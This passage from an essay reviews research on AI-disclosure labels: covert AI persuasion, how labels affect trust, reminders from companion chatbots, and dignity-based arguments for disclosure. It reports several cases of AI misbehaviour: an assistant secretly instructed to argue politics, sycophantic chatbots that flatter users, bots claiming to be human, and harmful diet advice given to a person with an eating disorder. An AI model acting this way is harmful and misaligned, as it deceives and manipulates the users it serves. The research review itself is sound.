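Paid participants in these experiments read a whole message or stay for a whole conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built an AI assistant and had 3,160 American voters use it for ordinary tasks. After four weeks, the researchers secretly instructed it to argue against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally.

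Eight weeks of this shifted people's views by 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero. A single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued its case shifted other people's views by 0.36. The researchers estimated that these effects would change a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month by 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. During the eight weeks, the subject rarely came up, and 40% of the users who were supposed to receive the arguments never did, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to encourage it.

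Everyone in that study knew the assistant was an AI but didn't know about its instructions, so they would have learned nothing new from a notice under Article 50(1). The small effect is reassuring about assistants that wait for users to raise a subject. It is weaker evidence about social bots, which can raise any subject but can't keep a stranger listening.

Large persuasive effects also fade. Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with 2,782 people five to ten months after their conversations. The models' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A label that prevents a few points of persuasion at the time may make very little difference by the next election, unless people keep hearing from the machine.

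### What labels cost honest users

Labels reliably change how people judge those who use them. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* summarises 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann, with more than 3,000 participants, in which people who disclosed using AI were trusted less, even when the audience already suspected it. This happened whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, according to *Unspectacular Feed* (2026). *LLM or Human?* (2026) describes a study by Rae in which readers trusted a text equally with or without an AI label, but thought its author less qualified and less hard-working when it was labelled.

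News publishers face the same problem. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) reviews research in which people judged headlines with an AI label to be less accurate and were less willing to share them, even when the headlines were true or written by a person. They seem to have misread the label as meaning that a machine had done everything without supervision. That misreading would hurt a publisher whose staff used AI only to polish a sentence.

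The results vary. In *From AI labels to trust*, a label made videos seem less authentic but did not directly change trust in them or willingness to share them. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), a British study, found few effects other than lower perceived accuracy. There is less solid evidence on news than the number of papers suggests, because many studies vary the author and the label together.

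Labels also affect how people see unlabelled content. If people get used to seeing machine-made posts marked, they may take an unmarked post to be genuine, which psychologists call the implied truth effect. *Unspectacular Feed* describes research on images in which labels led people to judge claims by the picture's origin, making them more receptive to false claims illustrated with human-made pictures and more sceptical of true claims illustrated with labelled ones.

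The penalty for disclosure falls only on people who disclose. A charity that labels its chatbot loses some trust, while a covert operator who ignores the rule keeps it and may gain credibility from everyone else's labels. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* adds that the distrust appears mainly where people believe that some of the content comes from machines and some doesn't, which is the situation partial compliance creates.

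### People who already know

Users of companion and therapy chatbots have usually chosen to talk to a machine, but they can still become attached to it. Krook (2025) recounts in *Manipulation and the AI Act* that Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote ELIZA, was startled by how quickly its users became emotionally involved. Frei and Sparzynski (2025), in *Why Simple Bot Transparency Won't Protect Users From AI Companions*, report that when a software update changes a companion's personality, some users feel as if they have lost a friend.

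Krook is most concerned about dependence that builds up over months of apparently trivial conversations. A chatbot can reinforce someone's low mood or give bad advice, and a lonely user may have nobody else to ask. In one case a chatbot gave weight-loss advice to a person with an eating disorder, and knowing it was a machine would not have made the advice safer.

The closest experimental evidence concerns sycophantic AI, which flatters users and agrees with them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people saw either no label, a basic AI notice, a warning about sycophancy, or a warning that also described its effects. The basic notice did not change their opinions of the system. The stronger warnings slightly reduced their trust in it, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, and their inclination to return, but had little effect on how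 far they followed its advice. Warnings worked much better in Orchinik and Rand's experiments, perhaps because their chatbot contradicted people, and disagreement is easier to resist than agreement.

California and Washington now require some companion chatbots to repeat at least every three hours that they are not human. Some argue that such reminders could be harmful as well as useless. According to Frei and Sparzynski, knowing that a chatbot is artificial can make people trust it more and tell it more about themselves, especially if they are socially anxious. Krook also cites growing evidence that AI labels deepen trust. This makes sense if a machine appeals to people partly because it won't judge them or gossip, since each reminder repeats that reassurance. A reminder could also be painful for an isolated person who relies on a companion chatbot for comfort. These arguments draw on research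 about people's awareness that they are talking to a machine, not on trials of reminders repeated every three hours over several months.

There are still reasons to keep the reminders. Krook cites an experiment in which some users took a chatbot for a person even after it had been identified as a machine, and chatbots with invented personalities sometimes claim to be human. Children may need to be told more than once. Regulators can also easily check that reminders appear at a fixed interval. Frei and Sparzynski suggest considering reminders only in emotional or intimate conversations, which would interrupt less but require the software to recognise such conversations.

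Some proposals would require the message to say more. A North Carolina bill would have companion services tell users that the program is a statistical model that imitates conversation and can't feel love. Users who know they are talking to software may still half believe that it cares about them, and the bill's wording addresses that belief, which "I am an AI" does not. Frei and Sparzynski would also give companies duties such as detecting a crisis and avoiding designs that encourage dependence.

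The BOT Act targeted deception meant to influence a purchase or a vote. A companion chatbot can harm a user who knows all the relevant facts, buys nothing and votes as before. That harm comes from the relationship, so telling the user that the companion is a machine does little to prevent it.

### Reasons that don't depend on the effect

Even if labels rarely change minds, people may still be owed them. The European ethics panel based its case on human dignity, and Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues reached a similar view, although their experiment shows that disclosure can have drawbacks. They argue that only the people who deal with machines may decide to let the machines pass as human, and that anything else would violate those people's autonomy and dignity.

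A machine can't ask permission to pose as a person without giving itself away, so people would have to agree to a general policy in advance. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues compare this to orchestras that hold auditions behind a screen, where juries accept not knowing who is playing because it leads to better decisions. The comparison shows that people could reasonably waive the right to know for some purposes, such as booking a table, but that a company can't waive it for them. The ethicist Brent Mittelstadt told Nature Middle East (2019) that he hoped for a right to know by default in most situations, or at least wherever someone could suffer material or psychological harm.

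Accountability is another reason, although an AI label alone does little for it. In the British experiment, people who learned the chatbot's purpose and instructions judged the campaign's methods less acceptable and wanted stronger penalties for it, but those who saw only the AI label did not. Hackenburg and colleagues found that people could hardly tell when a persuader, human or model, was making things up, so readers can't be the only check on accuracy. Someone has to be able to trace a false claim to the organisation responsible.

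Evidence also suggests that people care whether political contact comes from a human or a machine. For *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to imagine a campaign contacting them about an issue that mattered to them. People rated contact through an AI chatbot as less acceptable than contact through a human campaigner, by 0.58 points on a seven-point scale in the United States and 0.55 in Britain. They also thought worse of the organisation behind it. They were just as willing to take part, so they objected to the practice rather than the conversation. The study didn't directly measure demand for labels, but people who object to a campaign's use of machines can't hold it to account unless they know about it.
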